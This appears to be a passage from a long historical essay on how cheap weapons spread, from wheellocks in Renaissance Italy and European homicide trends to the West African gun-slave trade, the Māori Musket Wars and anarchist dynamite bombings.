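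In 1752, a year of peace, France spent between 3% and 7% of its national income on the military. By comparison, even the palace at Versailles took a minuscule part of the state budget, according to a review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*

Hoffman also uses the tournament to explain why rulers elsewhere fell behind with a technology that began in China. Rulers in eighteenth-century India had plenty of rivals, but raising taxes was too damaging politically. In Japan, the Tokugawa shogunate won outright and the contest stopped. China's main enemies were mounted nomads, and early guns were of little use against them. These explanations are plausible, but he fitted them to outcomes he already knew. He also has little price evidence from Asia. Muskets in early seventeenth-century China seem to have cost three to nine times as much as in England and France, relative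 to food, but the only Chinese prices in that comparison are two from one official's writings.

Historians have argued since the 1950s about whether gunpowder created the modern state. Michael Roberts began the debate by tracing the growth of royal authority, especially taxation, to new tactics adopted between 1560 and 1660. Fletcher's *The Firearm Revolution* (2026) describes how others moved the dates earlier or later, until Frank Jacob and Gilmar Visoni-Alonzo proposed in 2016 to drop the idea of a military revolution altogether. Hoffman's argument requires only that a ruler who could already tax gained more from cheap guns than one who couldn't, whether or not guns created the tax state. This fits Tilly's account of states built by war.

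### The gun under the cloak

Fletcher focuses mainly on what happened when guns spread beyond armies. A man with a matchlock had to carry a burning cord, which made it difficult to surprise anyone. The wheellock, which appeared in the early sixteenth century, had a clockwork mechanism that struck its own sparks. Its owner could load it at home, hide it under his clothes and fire it at once, which suited assassins and bandits.

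Governments reacted quickly. The Austrian duchy of Styria restricted handguns in 1517. The Habsburg lands prohibited wheellocks in 1518, and the Italian city-state of Ferrara followed in 1522. Sicily had banned small wheellocks by 1530, and Milan had banned wheellocks by 1538. Within a few decades such bans covered the Italian peninsula. In Bohemia, where the law of 1500 had forbidden only hunting with guns, the lords, knights and townsmen agreed on much broader controls in the 1520s. According to Christopher Nicholson's *Between Menace and Utility* (2010), guns had apparently played a part in much violence by then.

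The same governments were also arming people with guns. France and Spain fought over Italy from 1494 to 1559, and many of the small Italian states set up militias of local men to defend themselves. Fletcher's *Introducing "Firearms and the State in Sixteenth-Century Italy"* describes how these states gave the men guns and held shooting competitions to encourage practice. German towns also wanted their citizens armed. Citizens were more likely to be fined for failing to produce a working weapon than for owning an illegal one, according to Leiden Medievalists Blog's *A good guy with a sword*.

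Militiamen who had learned to shoot could also use guns to kill foxes or rob travellers. In Fletcher's account, guns spread from the militias to farms and bandits, and the bandits then gave everyone else a reason to want one. An anonymous writer from Perugia complained in the 1570s that every low shepherd now carried a wheellock over his shoulder. In 1553 a Venetian official reported that everyone in the gunmaking town of Gardone carried an arquebus (an early long gun), and that even the women carried two. His hostility to the inhabitants, whom he called untameable Lutherans, may have led him to exaggerate.

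People at the time disagreed about whether carrying a gun made anyone safer. One Venetian official believed that wider gun ownership had helped to reduce killings around Brescia, the city nearest to Gardone. A treatise written a couple of decades later, probably in the 1570s, argued that guns were of little use for self-defence. That argument is reasonable, because an ambusher can choose his moment, while his victim has to draw and aim after the attack has begun. But robbers may avoid people who look armed, and the archives would not record robberies prevented in this way.

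### What the bans achieved

Officials enforced some of the rules. Bologna issued licences to individuals, and Brescia licensed exports. Cities restricted carrying larger guns in streets, churches and markets, though people could usually keep them for hunting and protecting livestock. England had property qualifications, licences and a ban on the smallest guns, but exempted country people and those living near the coast or the Scottish border.

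Exceptions gradually weakened the ban on wheellocks. Men of high rank could get permission for themselves and their bodyguards, as they always had for swords, and travellers who feared robbers increasingly could too. Fletcher also found loopholes, corruption and smuggling. Governments kept reissuing their decrees, which Reason's reviewer takes as a sign that many people ignored them. We can't tell from this evidence how many people obeyed, because a ban that halved the number of hidden pistols in a city might leave much the same record of offenders and complaints as one that did nothing.

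Inkstick Media's *Drilling Down*, drawing on Fletcher's research, reports that only the Papal States tried to ban gun manufacture, and only briefly. The trade looks like a possible chokepoint, because barrels needed skilled metalworkers and many of those in northern Italy worked around Brescia. Other rulers restricted who could use guns instead, because they might need thousands of them at short notice. They also had to let gunmakers sell to civilians and foreigners, since military orders were too irregular to support them. Venice was more concerned with keeping its gunmakers than with what they made, and in 1548 it threatened to confiscate the property of some who had moved to Florence.

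Even a determined ruler would have struggled to control gun production alone, because a craftsman could cross a border in a day or two and a neighbour at war would welcome him. Some political writers of the time concluded that only an international agreement could stop the spread of guns. Italy's rulers chose defence over public order, according to New Books Network's *Catherine Fletcher, "The Firearm Revolution"*. That was a reasonable choice, given that foreign armies were marching through the peninsula.

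### Homicide fell while guns spread

Between 1550 and 1800, the homicide rate fell almost everywhere in western Europe that has records. A well-informed observer in 1550 might have predicted a long rise instead, because people carried hidden pistols on the streets and controls on them were weak. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications. Their averages for five regions, in killings per 100,000 people a year, are as follows:

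| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1399 | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 1400–1499 | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 1500–1599 | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |

*An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.*

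Any single figure here could be badly wrong. Medieval population counts are rough, and many killers never reached a court. In Amsterdam, a comparison of court records with inspections of dead bodies suggests that as few as a tenth of homicides led to a trial. The apparent drop in Germany around 1400 probably reflects a change in the kind of record that survives. But courts generally became better at catching killers, which would make the true decline steeper than the recorded one. Doctors could do little to save the wounded before the late nineteenth century, so better medicine explains little of the earlier decline. A 50% error in a town's population doesn't matter much when the rate falls by a factor of ten or more. The figures leave out deaths in war, which killed millions of Europeans in these centuries.

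The decline in homicide was interrupted between the 1580s and the 1610s, when rates rose sharply in England, Scandinavia and France before falling again. Randolph Roth, the historian who noticed this, suggests that the causes in England were population pressure, bad harvests, economic depression, a more military culture and soldiers returning from war. Cheap guns could also have contributed. A thirty-year rise followed by a fall would fit a lag in adapting to them, but it would also fit a run of bad harvests, and the homicide averages don't show how many victims were shot.

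The rate of killings in England fell from 7 to 1 between the sixteenth century and the late eighteenth, but this does not prove that guns were harmless. If guns raised the number of killings by half, the rate without them would have ended at about 0.7, and nobody could detect that difference in these data. The record does rule out a lasting rise in murder large enough to outweigh everything else that was changing.

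### Why cheap guns didn't bring more murder

One possible reason is that early guns were badly suited to the way most people killed each other. The typical homicide began as a quarrel between men, often in or near a tavern. In sixteenth-century Arras, in northern France, 45% of recorded homicides happened in or just outside taverns. A man could draw a knife in a second, but he had to fetch his matchlock from home and light its cord before he could fire it. A loaded wheellock was quicker, but it fired only one shot and might misfire. Guns therefore made it little easier to kill someone in a brawl, though they helped a good deal in an ambush.

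This can't be the whole explanation, because killers in some places did use slow guns. Roth found that guns accounted for 70% of known adult homicides in Vermont between 1760 and 1790, according to History News Network. Those years included the Revolutionary War, and Vermont was a thinly settled frontier where most killings may not have been tavern brawls, but its people had much the same guns as Europeans. By the end of the 18th century, New England had only about one homicide a year per 100,000 adults, so people could be well armed with these guns and still seldom commit murder.

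It seems more likely that fewer men wanted to fight. Women made up about 7% of homicide victims in northern Europe before 1600 and 27% by the eighteenth century. As total homicides fell, killings within the family also became a larger share of them. Both changes suggest that the decline was mostly in public fights between men. In the equation for expected harm, the share of people who could obtain a gun rose, but the number willing to kill fell by more.

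Courts probably contributed to the decline. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living respectably. By the end of the sixteenth century, judges in much of Europe treated such a killing as a crime for the state to punish, often by hanging, and the timing of this change fits the decline fairly well.

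Policing does not explain the fall in homicide well. Italian cities had large forces, with one officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, yet everyday violence continued. England had no comparable bureaucracy and one of the lowest homicide rates in Europe. The Low Countries never had a strong central government, and their rate fell early too. An army that can take a fortress isn't necessarily much help in preventing everyday violence, and these cases weaken the argument that cheap guns reduced homicide by building strong states.

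Changing manners are another possible explanation for the decline in violence. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that kings turned warlike nobles into courtiers, who had to control their tempers to get ahead, and that other classes then copied them. Trade also discouraged violence, because people who depend on one another have more to lose from a fight. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles were about 4% of the population but 18% of recorded violent offenders. In Amsterdam after about 1620, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Eisner's *Modernity Strikes Back?* also favours a cultural explanation, based on changing ideals of how to live, but he concedes that scholars mostly devised such theories after seeing the trend. Saying that people became less violent because they learned self-control also comes close to describing the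 decline instead of explaining it.

Italy is the best place to compare these ideas, because it had early guns, busy courts, many police and polished manners, and its homicide rate stayed high the longest. Rome still had more than ten killings per 100,000 people around 1840. Guns do not seem to explain this. The few Italian estimates from before 1500 are higher than the later ones, so Italy was violent before the wheellock existed. The gap with the north opened because northern rates fell faster, and northerners had guns too. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that guns make whole countries safer, as the official thought they had made Brescia.

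In Bologna, a powerful criminal court was not enough to keep homicide down. Colin Rose (2019), in *A Renaissance of Violence*, studied more than 700 homicide trials there and found that killing increased after a series of crises in the early seventeenth century, including the plague of 1630. By 1660 the city had the highest homicide rate ever recorded in Europe, according to Brock University's *Violence in 17th century Italy has modern policy lessons* (2019). That is a bold claim, since some of Eisner's medieval estimates exceed 100 per 100,000. The court prosecuted homicide as a capital crime, but Rose's *Homicide in North Italy* (2015) describes judges who preferred exile to execution and could not stop families from taking revenge.

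Rose argues in *Violence past and present* (2019) that people turn to violence when they stop trusting their institutions. Roth reached a similar conclusion about New England, as did Peter Blastenbrei, a historian of crime in Rome, about Italy. Trust is hard to measure in a seventeenth-century city, and a rising murder rate would also reduce it. But trust explains the violence in Italy better than the number of police or the strength of the courts does.

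Italians still used guns in feuds. Joe Tryner's 2024 thesis on sixteenth-century Bologna, *'The Rascal with his fire stick'*, finds that people used them for vendettas, robbery and displays of honour, often without firing them. Showing a gun at a rival's door could frighten his whole household, but homicide rates would not include the incident unless someone died.

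## Imported muskets in West Africa and New Zealand

Europeans made their own handguns, which became cheaper over centuries. West Africans and Māori bought muskets from foreign ships rather than making them, so a community's access depended on how close it lived to a port and what it had to sell. Imports grew from very few to many thousands within decades, and this sudden supply plausibly led to much more killing and capture in both places.

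### How guns could pay for themselves

Few guns reached West Africa before the late seventeenth century. The matchlock worked badly in a tropical climate, and the Catholic Church forbade its sale to non-Christians. Dutch traders, as Protestants, ignored the ban, followed by the English and then the Portuguese, who feared losing business. By the 1680s the more reliable flintlock was replacing the matchlock. *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2018) cites one estimate that yearly imports grew from 20,000 guns in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s, and another that they reached 300,000 to 400,000 by the end of the century.

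The gun-slave cycle theory holds that these guns led to more slave raiding, and that the captives were then sold for more guns. Suppose a chief near the coast sells prisoners to a slave ship for muskets and powder. His men can now raid a neighbouring village at less risk, so he has more people to sell the next year. The neighbours want muskets for protection, but the ships have come mainly for slaves. To pay for guns, the neighbours raid people farther inland who have none. Everyone might be safer if nobody raided, but a village that held back would soon face armed raiders and have no guns to defend itself. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described this in 1974 as an arms race in which the choice was to raid or be raided.

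European traders were in a similar position. Every gun arrived on a European ship, so the ships were a possible chokepoint, but a captain who refused to sell guns would have lost business to one who sold them.

The Dutch director at Elmina, a fort on the coast of what is now Ghana, described something like the cycle in 1730. He wrote that European guns and powder had "caused terrible wars between the Kings and Princes" of the region, and that the hope of easy profit kept them fighting. Inland, the state of Denkyira had been selling captives and gold for guns. Several of its neighbours formed the Asante Confederation, got guns, cut off Denkyira's supply and won their independence in 1701. By 1750 Asante claimed most of present-day Ghana, and its rulers controlled their northern territories by keeping guns out. Contrary to Orwell's rule, muskets here helped whoever controlled the route to the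 coast.

### Gunpowder and slave exports

Whatley tested the theory with yearly British trade figures from 1699 to 1807. British customs officers did not list guns separately, so he used gunpowder, which may be a better measure anyway. Guns vary in quality and last for years, while powder is fairly uniform and spoils quickly in humid air, so a year's imports roughly indicate how much people could shoot. He compared the powder with the number of slaves British ships bought and the value of all the goods they traded for them.

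Powder imports and slave purchases rose together over the century, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't show that guns caused enslavement. If planters in the Americas wanted more slaves, merchants would send more ships carrying more of everything, including powder.

Whatley therefore used an error-correction model, which estimates the normal long-run relationship between the series and then what happens after one of them departs from it. The model can test whether slave exports rose the year after powder imports were higher than that relationship would predict. A one-year delay would make sense if people needed time to use the powder in raids and march their captives to the coast.

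Slave exports tended to rise, but the evidence is not strong. When powder was 10% above its long-run level, slave exports grew by about 1.2% the next year, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about one time in five. Part of the problem is that Africans sold some of the people they captured with British powder to French or Portuguese ships. Whatley adjusted for this by giving powder more weight in years when British ships dominated their main ports. This raised the effect to 1.5% and lowered the probability of getting it by chance to about one in 20. However, the British probably also bought more slaves in those years, so the adjustment itself may have created some of the link.

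The evidence for the other half of the cycle is clearer. After slave exports rose, powder imports kept growing for another two or three years.

Whatley writes that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years. He appears to have meant 0.5%, because his simpler regressions give 0.36% to 0.40% over the same period, and he describes the two sets of results as similar. Based on the simpler regressions, doubling the gunpowder would have increased the number of people sold by roughly 30%, even if the total value of trade goods stayed the same. That is a large effect in a trade that carried more than 13 million people across the Atlantic.

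Whatley replaced gunpowder with 17 other categories of goods, one at a time, to check whether any imported goods would show the same pattern. Thirteen had no significant effect, but wrought iron, glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one group of textiles did. Wrought iron may have included guns, so that result arguably supports the theory. The other three are harder to reconcile with it, since goods such as glass were not used to capture people, and chance would produce only one or two significant results in 17 tries. Some of gunpowder's apparent effect may therefore come from trade in general.

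He also looked for changes in the powder supply that were unrelated to the demand for slaves. When European wars ended, British powder makers lost their government orders and had cheap powder to sell in Africa. Using only these changes, he found a slightly larger effect, of 1.8% to 1.9% for each 10% increase in powder. But peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, which could have raised slave purchases directly. The makers' spare capacity was also a weak predictor of powder exports, which makes the estimate less reliable.

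### What the powder figures leave out

Many historians think the gun-slave cycle is too simple. Some argue that African rulers fought for political reasons and sold the prisoners afterwards. The Asante king Osei Bonsu told a British consul around 1820, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." He had good reason to describe his wars that way, but the claim could be partly true. The historian John Thornton thinks African armies were growing for internal reasons and bought more guns as a result. Whatley's finding that powder imports rose after slave exports fits Thornton's view as well as it fits the gun-slave cycle.

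The powder figures also don't show what people did with the guns. The historian David Northrup thinks most guns in the Bight of Biafra, in what is now southeastern Nigeria, went to ordinary people for hunting, self-defence and firing during funerals. More recent work by G. Ugo Nwokeji describes how the Aro, a trading network there, used force to expand inland in the mid-eighteenth century, as slave exports from the region were growing. Whatley's figures cover the whole British trade, so they can't settle a disagreement about one region.

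Some powerful states relied little on guns. The kingdom of Oyo, in what is now Nigeria, fought mainly with cavalry, and in 1730 it forced Dahomey, whose army had muskets, to pay tribute. Guns were still rare in the highland state of Futa Jallon in 1794, though its rulers sold slaves for them whenever they could. People could evidently capture large numbers of slaves without many muskets, as raiders on horseback had done for centuries before the Atlantic trade.

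The economists James Fenske and Namrata Kala found that after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, conflict among Africans increased in areas the trade had affected. They suggest that in West Africa, where slave exports fell, rulers who had lost income and influence turned to violence against their rivals. Their study doesn't isolate the effect of guns, but it shows that violence did not simply rise and fall with the number of people sold.

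Guns probably increased enslavement in West Africa, but they did so because buyers on the coast would pay for almost any number of captives. Without that demand, raiders with muskets would have had much less to gain.

### The Musket Wars

Māori tribes fought one another long before they had guns, mostly hand to hand with wooden and stone clubs. The first muskets made little difference. *The musket-wars period*, in the New Zealand government's encyclopedia Te Ara, describes a battle in about 1807 at Moremonui, in the far north, where Ngāpuhi warriors with a few muskets lost to a well-planned ambush by Ngāti Whātua, who had none. The muskets were slow to reload, and Ngāpuhi had little practice with them.

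Ngāpuhi lived around the Bay of Islands, the port that European ships visited most, which gave them a near monopoly on the early gun trade (Hepburn-Roper 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). Visitors in 1820 estimated that Ngāpuhi had about 500 muskets (Bentley 1997, *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*). Their leader Hongi Hika visited England that year, and on his way home in 1821 he exchanged the gifts he had received there for at least 300 more muskets.

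Over the next few years he defeated tribe after tribe across the northern half of the North Island. At Mātakitaki, in the Waikato, many people inside the fortified village had never heard gunfire. They panicked and ran, a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed, and many died in the crush. RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a history broadcast, puts the death toll at up to 1,500. Evidently, a new weapon can cause many deaths through fear, but it loses this advantage once people are used to it.

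Ngāpuhi also had a cycle, in which they put captives to work producing goods to trade for more muskets, according to Te Papa, the national museum. Other tribes hurried to buy guns, and some of those driven from their land attacked people farther away. Ngāti Toa were expelled from the west coast of the North Island in 1821, moved south, and by 1827 had begun conquering much of the northern South Island.

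The change that mattered in New Zealand was that people could now get muskets at all, which prices alone don't show. Muskets did not become much cheaper during the worst of the fighting. According to Te Ara, between 1814 and 1827 the price of a musket went from 150 baskets of potatoes and eight pigs to 200 baskets or 15 pigs, then settled at 120 baskets or ten pigs. The price peaked at the height of the northern raids, presumably because so many people wanted guns at once.

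Potatoes, another European import, also made war easier to sustain. They produced more food per hectare than kūmara, the local sweet potato, and women and slaves could grow them, whereas custom required men to grow kūmara. Potatoes therefore freed men to fight, fed them on long expeditions and left a surplus to trade for guns. The historian James Belich has suggested calling the conflicts the Potato Wars. Angela Ballara, another historian, argues that the wars were about custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets, although guns made them more destructive.

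### How many people died

The usual estimate is about 20,000 deaths, direct and indirect, but nobody kept a count. Te Ara's *Early population estimates* suggests perhaps 700 war deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, compared with 4,000 a year from all causes. The economist Simon Chapple (2019), in *250 years after Captain Cook's arrival*, found estimates of 300 to 2,000 war deaths a year. These estimates cover different periods, and some don't define which deaths they include.

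The size of the population is also in doubt. The conventional figure for 1769 is 100,000, which originated as a guess by a naturalist on Cook's second voyage. Chapple argues from population densities in medieval Iceland and the Chatham Islands that it may have been 200,000 or more. The death rate depends heavily on which figures we choose:

| War deaths a year | Rate per 100,000 if the population was 100,000 | Rate per 100,000 if it was 200,000 |
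|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 150 |
| 700 | 700 | 350 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The highest rate is 13 times the lowest. But even the lowest would be terrible for a war lasting decades, so the Musket Wars were almost certainly very deadly.

It is harder to know how much of the killing was new, because no one has a reliable death rate for the wars before muskets. Those wars were often small and ritualised, but perhaps 16,000 warriors fought with traditional weapons at the battle of Hingakaka, which some historians date to 1807. *Martial arts*, Wendy Pond's review of a history of the Musket Wars, warns against assuming that guns made fighting forces larger. The best evidence that muskets increased the killing is the series of one-sided victories in the 1820s, when tribes with hundreds of guns attacked tribes with few or none.

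### Why the killing fell

By around 1830 almost every tribe had muskets, and uneasy truces followed. According to NZHistory, a government history site, there were "no more easy victories" once everyone had guns. The number of guns can't have mattered most, because they kept arriving as the wars wound down. Hepburn-Roper found from Sydney shipping records that traders sent more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s. But some accounts put the peak of the violence in 1832 and 1833, so the fighting did not stop as soon as the tribes were equally armed.

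Māori also redesigned their fortified villages, called pā. Te Ara's *Musket costs* describes an outer fence that slowed attackers at close range while defenders fired from a trench behind an inner fence. Builders later angled the walls so that defenders could shoot along them, and hung bundles of green flax to absorb bullets. Any tribe could dig trenches and gather timber and flax, but the new pā did little for people who had no muskets to defend them with. The adaptation lag, counted from Hongi Hika's campaigns to the truces, was about ten years, and raiders emptied whole districts in that time.

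Exhaustion contributed too. Tribes had spent years growing food to buy guns and sending men on long campaigns, while European diseases killed many people at home. But exhaustion is hard to separate from stalemate, because people tire of war sooner when they stop winning. Ngāpuhi also became less dangerous after Hongi Hika died of a battle wound in 1828.

Christianity probably did more to help tribes make peace than to make them want it. Chiefs had ignored the missionaries for years. NZHistory's *End of the wars* explains that the missionaries gained influence in the 1830s, when rivals were looking for a way to stop fighting without losing face.

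British rule came too late to explain most of the decline. Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840, partly because officials were uneasy about traders arming the tribes, so the wars helped bring about British rule. The new government may have kept some disputes from restarting. In 1845, for example, a bishop and a British major talked two tribes out of a battle. But British troops were fighting Māori in the north that year, and larger wars followed in the 1860s.

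Of these causes, the spread of guns to nearly everyone and the pā that made them useful in defence best explain why conquest stopped being easy. Exhaustion and Christianity help explain why people then made peace instead of continuing to fight on even terms.

### Unequal guns and no common ruler

The histories of West Africa and New Zealand suggest that a new weapon does the most harm while some groups have it and their neighbours don't, and no higher authority can protect the weaker side. The 1835 invasion of the Chatham Islands fits this pattern well. By then most mainland tribes could defend themselves, but the Moriori, who lived on the islands, had no muskets and traditionally avoided killing. Two mainland groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed there on a European ship, killed many of the Moriori and enslaved the rest.

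Having muskets first was not enough for Ngāpuhi to win at Moremonui, where they had only a few poor guns and little practice using them. An observer in 1808 might reasonably have concluded that the musket was overrated, but the danger came a decade later, when Ngāpuhi had hundreds of guns and had learned to use them.

West Africa fits this explanation less well, because people there imported guns for more than a century without reaching anything like the truces of 1830. One reason may be that access stayed unequal. Asante's rulers kept guns from reaching the north, and in 1794 Futa Jallon still had few guns, while almost all of its Susu neighbours near the coast had them.

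The other reason is probably the market for captives. Māori could buy muskets with potatoes, pigs and flax, and once a tribe had enough guns it could go back to normal work, but an African ruler who had enough guns could still sell captives for cloth, iron or rum. Weapons made up only about a fifth to a quarter of the goods that British ships carried to Africa late in the century, so most of the payment for slaves was in other goods. Arming everyone equally may do little to end violence if attackers can still find weaker victims and sell what they take.

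There is less evidence about the effect of a common ruler. New Zealand had no central government before 1840, and only about 2,000 Europeans lived there permanently, according to *Food, warfare and the impact of Atlantic capitalism in Aotearoa/New Zealand* (Fitzpatrick 2004). Ships from several countries competed for trade along its coasts, so nobody could have enforced a limit on guns even if the tribes had agreed on one. But neither case includes the comparison we would need, a similar region that had a common ruler and got muskets at the same time. Asante and Dahomey were strong states that used their strength to capture people outside their borders. A stronger state may protect its own subjects from a cheap weapon while making that weapon more dangerous for everyone else.

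## Dynamite and political bombing, 1867 to 1930

A bomb allowed one person to attack a government, whereas muskets had favoured groups that could put hundreds of armed men in the field. In January 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw three homemade bombs at the carriage of the French emperor Napoleon III outside the Paris opera house. *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"* (Crossland, 2021) reports that the bombs killed eight people and wounded 156. The emperor survived.

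Newspapers reported far more Orsini bombs than people used. In 1861 they reported that enemies of Abraham Lincoln were making 10,000 similar grenades to kill him, although the alleged plotters meant to shoot him. In 1872, a year after the revolutionary Paris Commune fell, a police official claimed to have seized 24,000 Orsini bombs, and a British newspaper reported that freed prisoners in the city had another 2,000. Nobody set off any of those 2,000 in Paris, and Crossland doubts that they existed. He finds that people rarely used the weapon in the 1870s. Some of the "bombs" in the few attacks were fireworks that shops sold under Orsini's name.

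The materials for an Orsini bomb were cheap, but a group had to find someone who knew the design. In 1865 a Russian revolutionary group called Hell spent what little money it had on sending a man to Geneva for the plans. The committee that supposedly had them turned out not to exist, and he had to beg for his fare home.

### Why dynamite spread

Chemists had known since 1847 how to make nitroglycerine, which was far stronger than gunpowder but killed many of the people who handled it. In 1867 the Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, a form of it that was slightly weaker and much safer. By 1874 he had founded dynamite companies in more than ten countries, according to the blogger dynomight, in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*

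Mines and railways bought dynamite in huge quantities, and other manufacturers copied it until there were as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict a product that so many businesses needed. Armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery, but dynamite was too unstable for that, so bombers learned to put it into small devices before soldiers did. These details come from Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2019), as reviewed in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021).

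Dynamite lowered the cost of materials and removed the most dangerous part of the work, making the explosive, since a bomber could buy or steal it ready-made. Building a reliable bomb from it still took skill. When Russian revolutionaries prepared to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, three men worked for fifteen hours to make four bombs. The attacker still had to get close to the target, and often died in the attack or was executed.

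In 1876 Nobel told Bertha von Suttner, later a famous peace campaigner, that dynamite was too weak and that he wished to invent something of "such frightful efficacy for wholesale destruction" that wars would become impossible. He later suggested that germ weapons might have this effect. The idea has some merit, and Orwell expected something similar from the atomic bomb. But it requires a weapon that can do enormous harm and an enemy with something to lose. Dynamite wasn't destructive enough, and it couldn't deter a man who already expected to be executed.

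### Four bombing campaigns

The first famous killing with dynamite came in March 1881, fourteen years after Nobel's patent, when the Russian group Narodnaya Volya (People's Will) killed the tsar as he got out of his carriage. The group wanted to force political change on an autocracy.

Irish republicans known as Fenians began bombing British cities the same year and continued until 1885. Irish Americans planned and paid for the campaign, according to The Irish Story's *'One skilled scientist is worth an army'*. The bombers used timers, which let them leave before the explosion. They attacked public buildings, police stations, barracks and the London Underground, where one bombing in 1883 injured 70 people.

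Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state, were the most feared bombers of the 1890s. A congress of revolutionaries in London endorsed "propaganda by the deed" in 1881. The phrase's first advocates had mostly meant insurrection, but it came to mean attacks intended to inspire the poor to revolt. A Frenchman known as Ravachol set off bombs in Paris in 1892, and imitators attacked the Chamber of Deputies and a café. In 1893 Santiago Salvador killed about thirty people at the Barcelona opera.

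Many foreign newspapers called the Barcelona attack a dynamite outrage, but Salvador had used close copies of Orsini's bomb. Dynamite made anarchists famous, but their most consequential killings required only weapons that had existed for centuries. Between 1894 and 1901 they killed the president of France, the prime minister of Spain, the empress of Austria, the king of Italy and the president of the United States, stabbing two of them and shooting the other three.

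Anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book. In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police in Haymarket Square, Chicago. In 1919 followers of the Italian anarchist Luigi Galleani bombed seven cities almost simultaneously. A bomb on Wall Street in September 1920 killed between 30 and 38 people, depending on the source, and injured more than 200. That bombing remained the deadliest terrorist attack in American history until the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, according to *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009). Several historians suspect Mario Buda, a follower of Galleani, of carrying it out.

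### How many people died

The historian Richard Bach Jensen has made the most careful counts of deaths from anarchist attacks. His first total was at least 160 dead outside Russia. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (Jensen 2015) raises the total to more than 220, but it covers two more years and includes attacks only alleged to be the work of anarchists.

| Place and period | Killed | Injured | Whose victims |
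|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Russia, 1880–1914 | at least 160 | about 500 | Anarchists |
| Outside Russia, 1878–1914 | over 220 | over 750 | Real or alleged anarchists |
| Russia, 1906–1907 | 4,000 | – | All political killers |
| United States, 1914–1920 | 52–62 | – | Anarchist bombers |
| Catalonia, 1919–1923 | over 700 | – | Anarchist and employers' gunmen |

*The first three rows, and the last, include guns and other weapons as well as bombs.*

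Even the higher count outside Russia averages about six deaths a year. Eisner puts the homicide rate in late eighteenth-century England, one of the lowest in his data, at 1 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a country of 30 million would have 300 homicides in a year, more than anarchists killed outside Russia in 37 years.

Many people nevertheless believed that anarchists threatened civilisation. Kaiser Wilhelm II stayed away from Egypt in 1898 because he feared the Italian anarchists living there. Newspapers connected attacks that had nothing to do with one another, or with anarchism, and described a worldwide conspiracy. Jensen finds that no large conspiracy existed, with one or two exceptions.

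Rulers such as the Kaiser had more reason to be afraid than their subjects did. Anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912. If we guess that about 100 people held such positions at any time, their yearly risk of being killed this way was about 400 per 100,000, hundreds of times the ordinary English homicide rate. The people most in danger also decided how governments should respond, which may help explain why the response was so large.

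The Russian figures are far higher. The historian Anna Geifman estimates that anarchists committed at least half of the 4,000 political murders of 1906 and 1907. Jensen later put the worldwide anarchist toll, including Russia, at possibly over 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with her estimate. The killing in Russia increased after the revolution of 1905 caused a temporary collapse of central authority. Catalonia after 1919 was similar, with a weak government and an army that sided with one group of gunmen. Cheap dynamite killed many more people where the state could no longer keep order. Its availability doesn't explain the increase in Russia, because revolutionaries there had already used it for decades.

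### Laws, detectives and informers

Britain had regulated the making and sale of dynamite since the Explosives Act of 1875, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*. It went much further in April 1883. Police had discovered a nitroglycerine factory in Birmingham and arrested a man in London with about 90 kilograms of what they believed was the same liquid, according to the home secretary's statement in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Four days later the Explosive Substances Bill passed both Houses in one night.

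The new law let magistrates question witnesses on oath before anyone had been arrested, and compelled witnesses to answer even if their answers incriminated them. It also made the accused prove their innocence, and punished preparations for a bombing with up to fourteen years' penal servitude. Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader in the Lords, attacked the bill as drawn up in a panic, but no other peer supported him, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week*. The law did not stop the Fenians quickly, since they bombed London again in 1884 and 1885, but it may have made them easier to convict.

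Cronin argues that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, and that bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate, until it dealt with their social causes. She also found that the great majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Bombers may have depended on a nearby supply, in which case controls on factories and shops might have restricted their access. The pattern could also reflect where manufacturers built, presumably near mines and industrial towns, which also had angry workers and newspapers to report an explosion. The comparison between Europe and the United States is also weak, because Spain had bombings for years after it passed harsh laws against bombers in 1894 and 1896, although punishing bombers is not the same as controlling sales.

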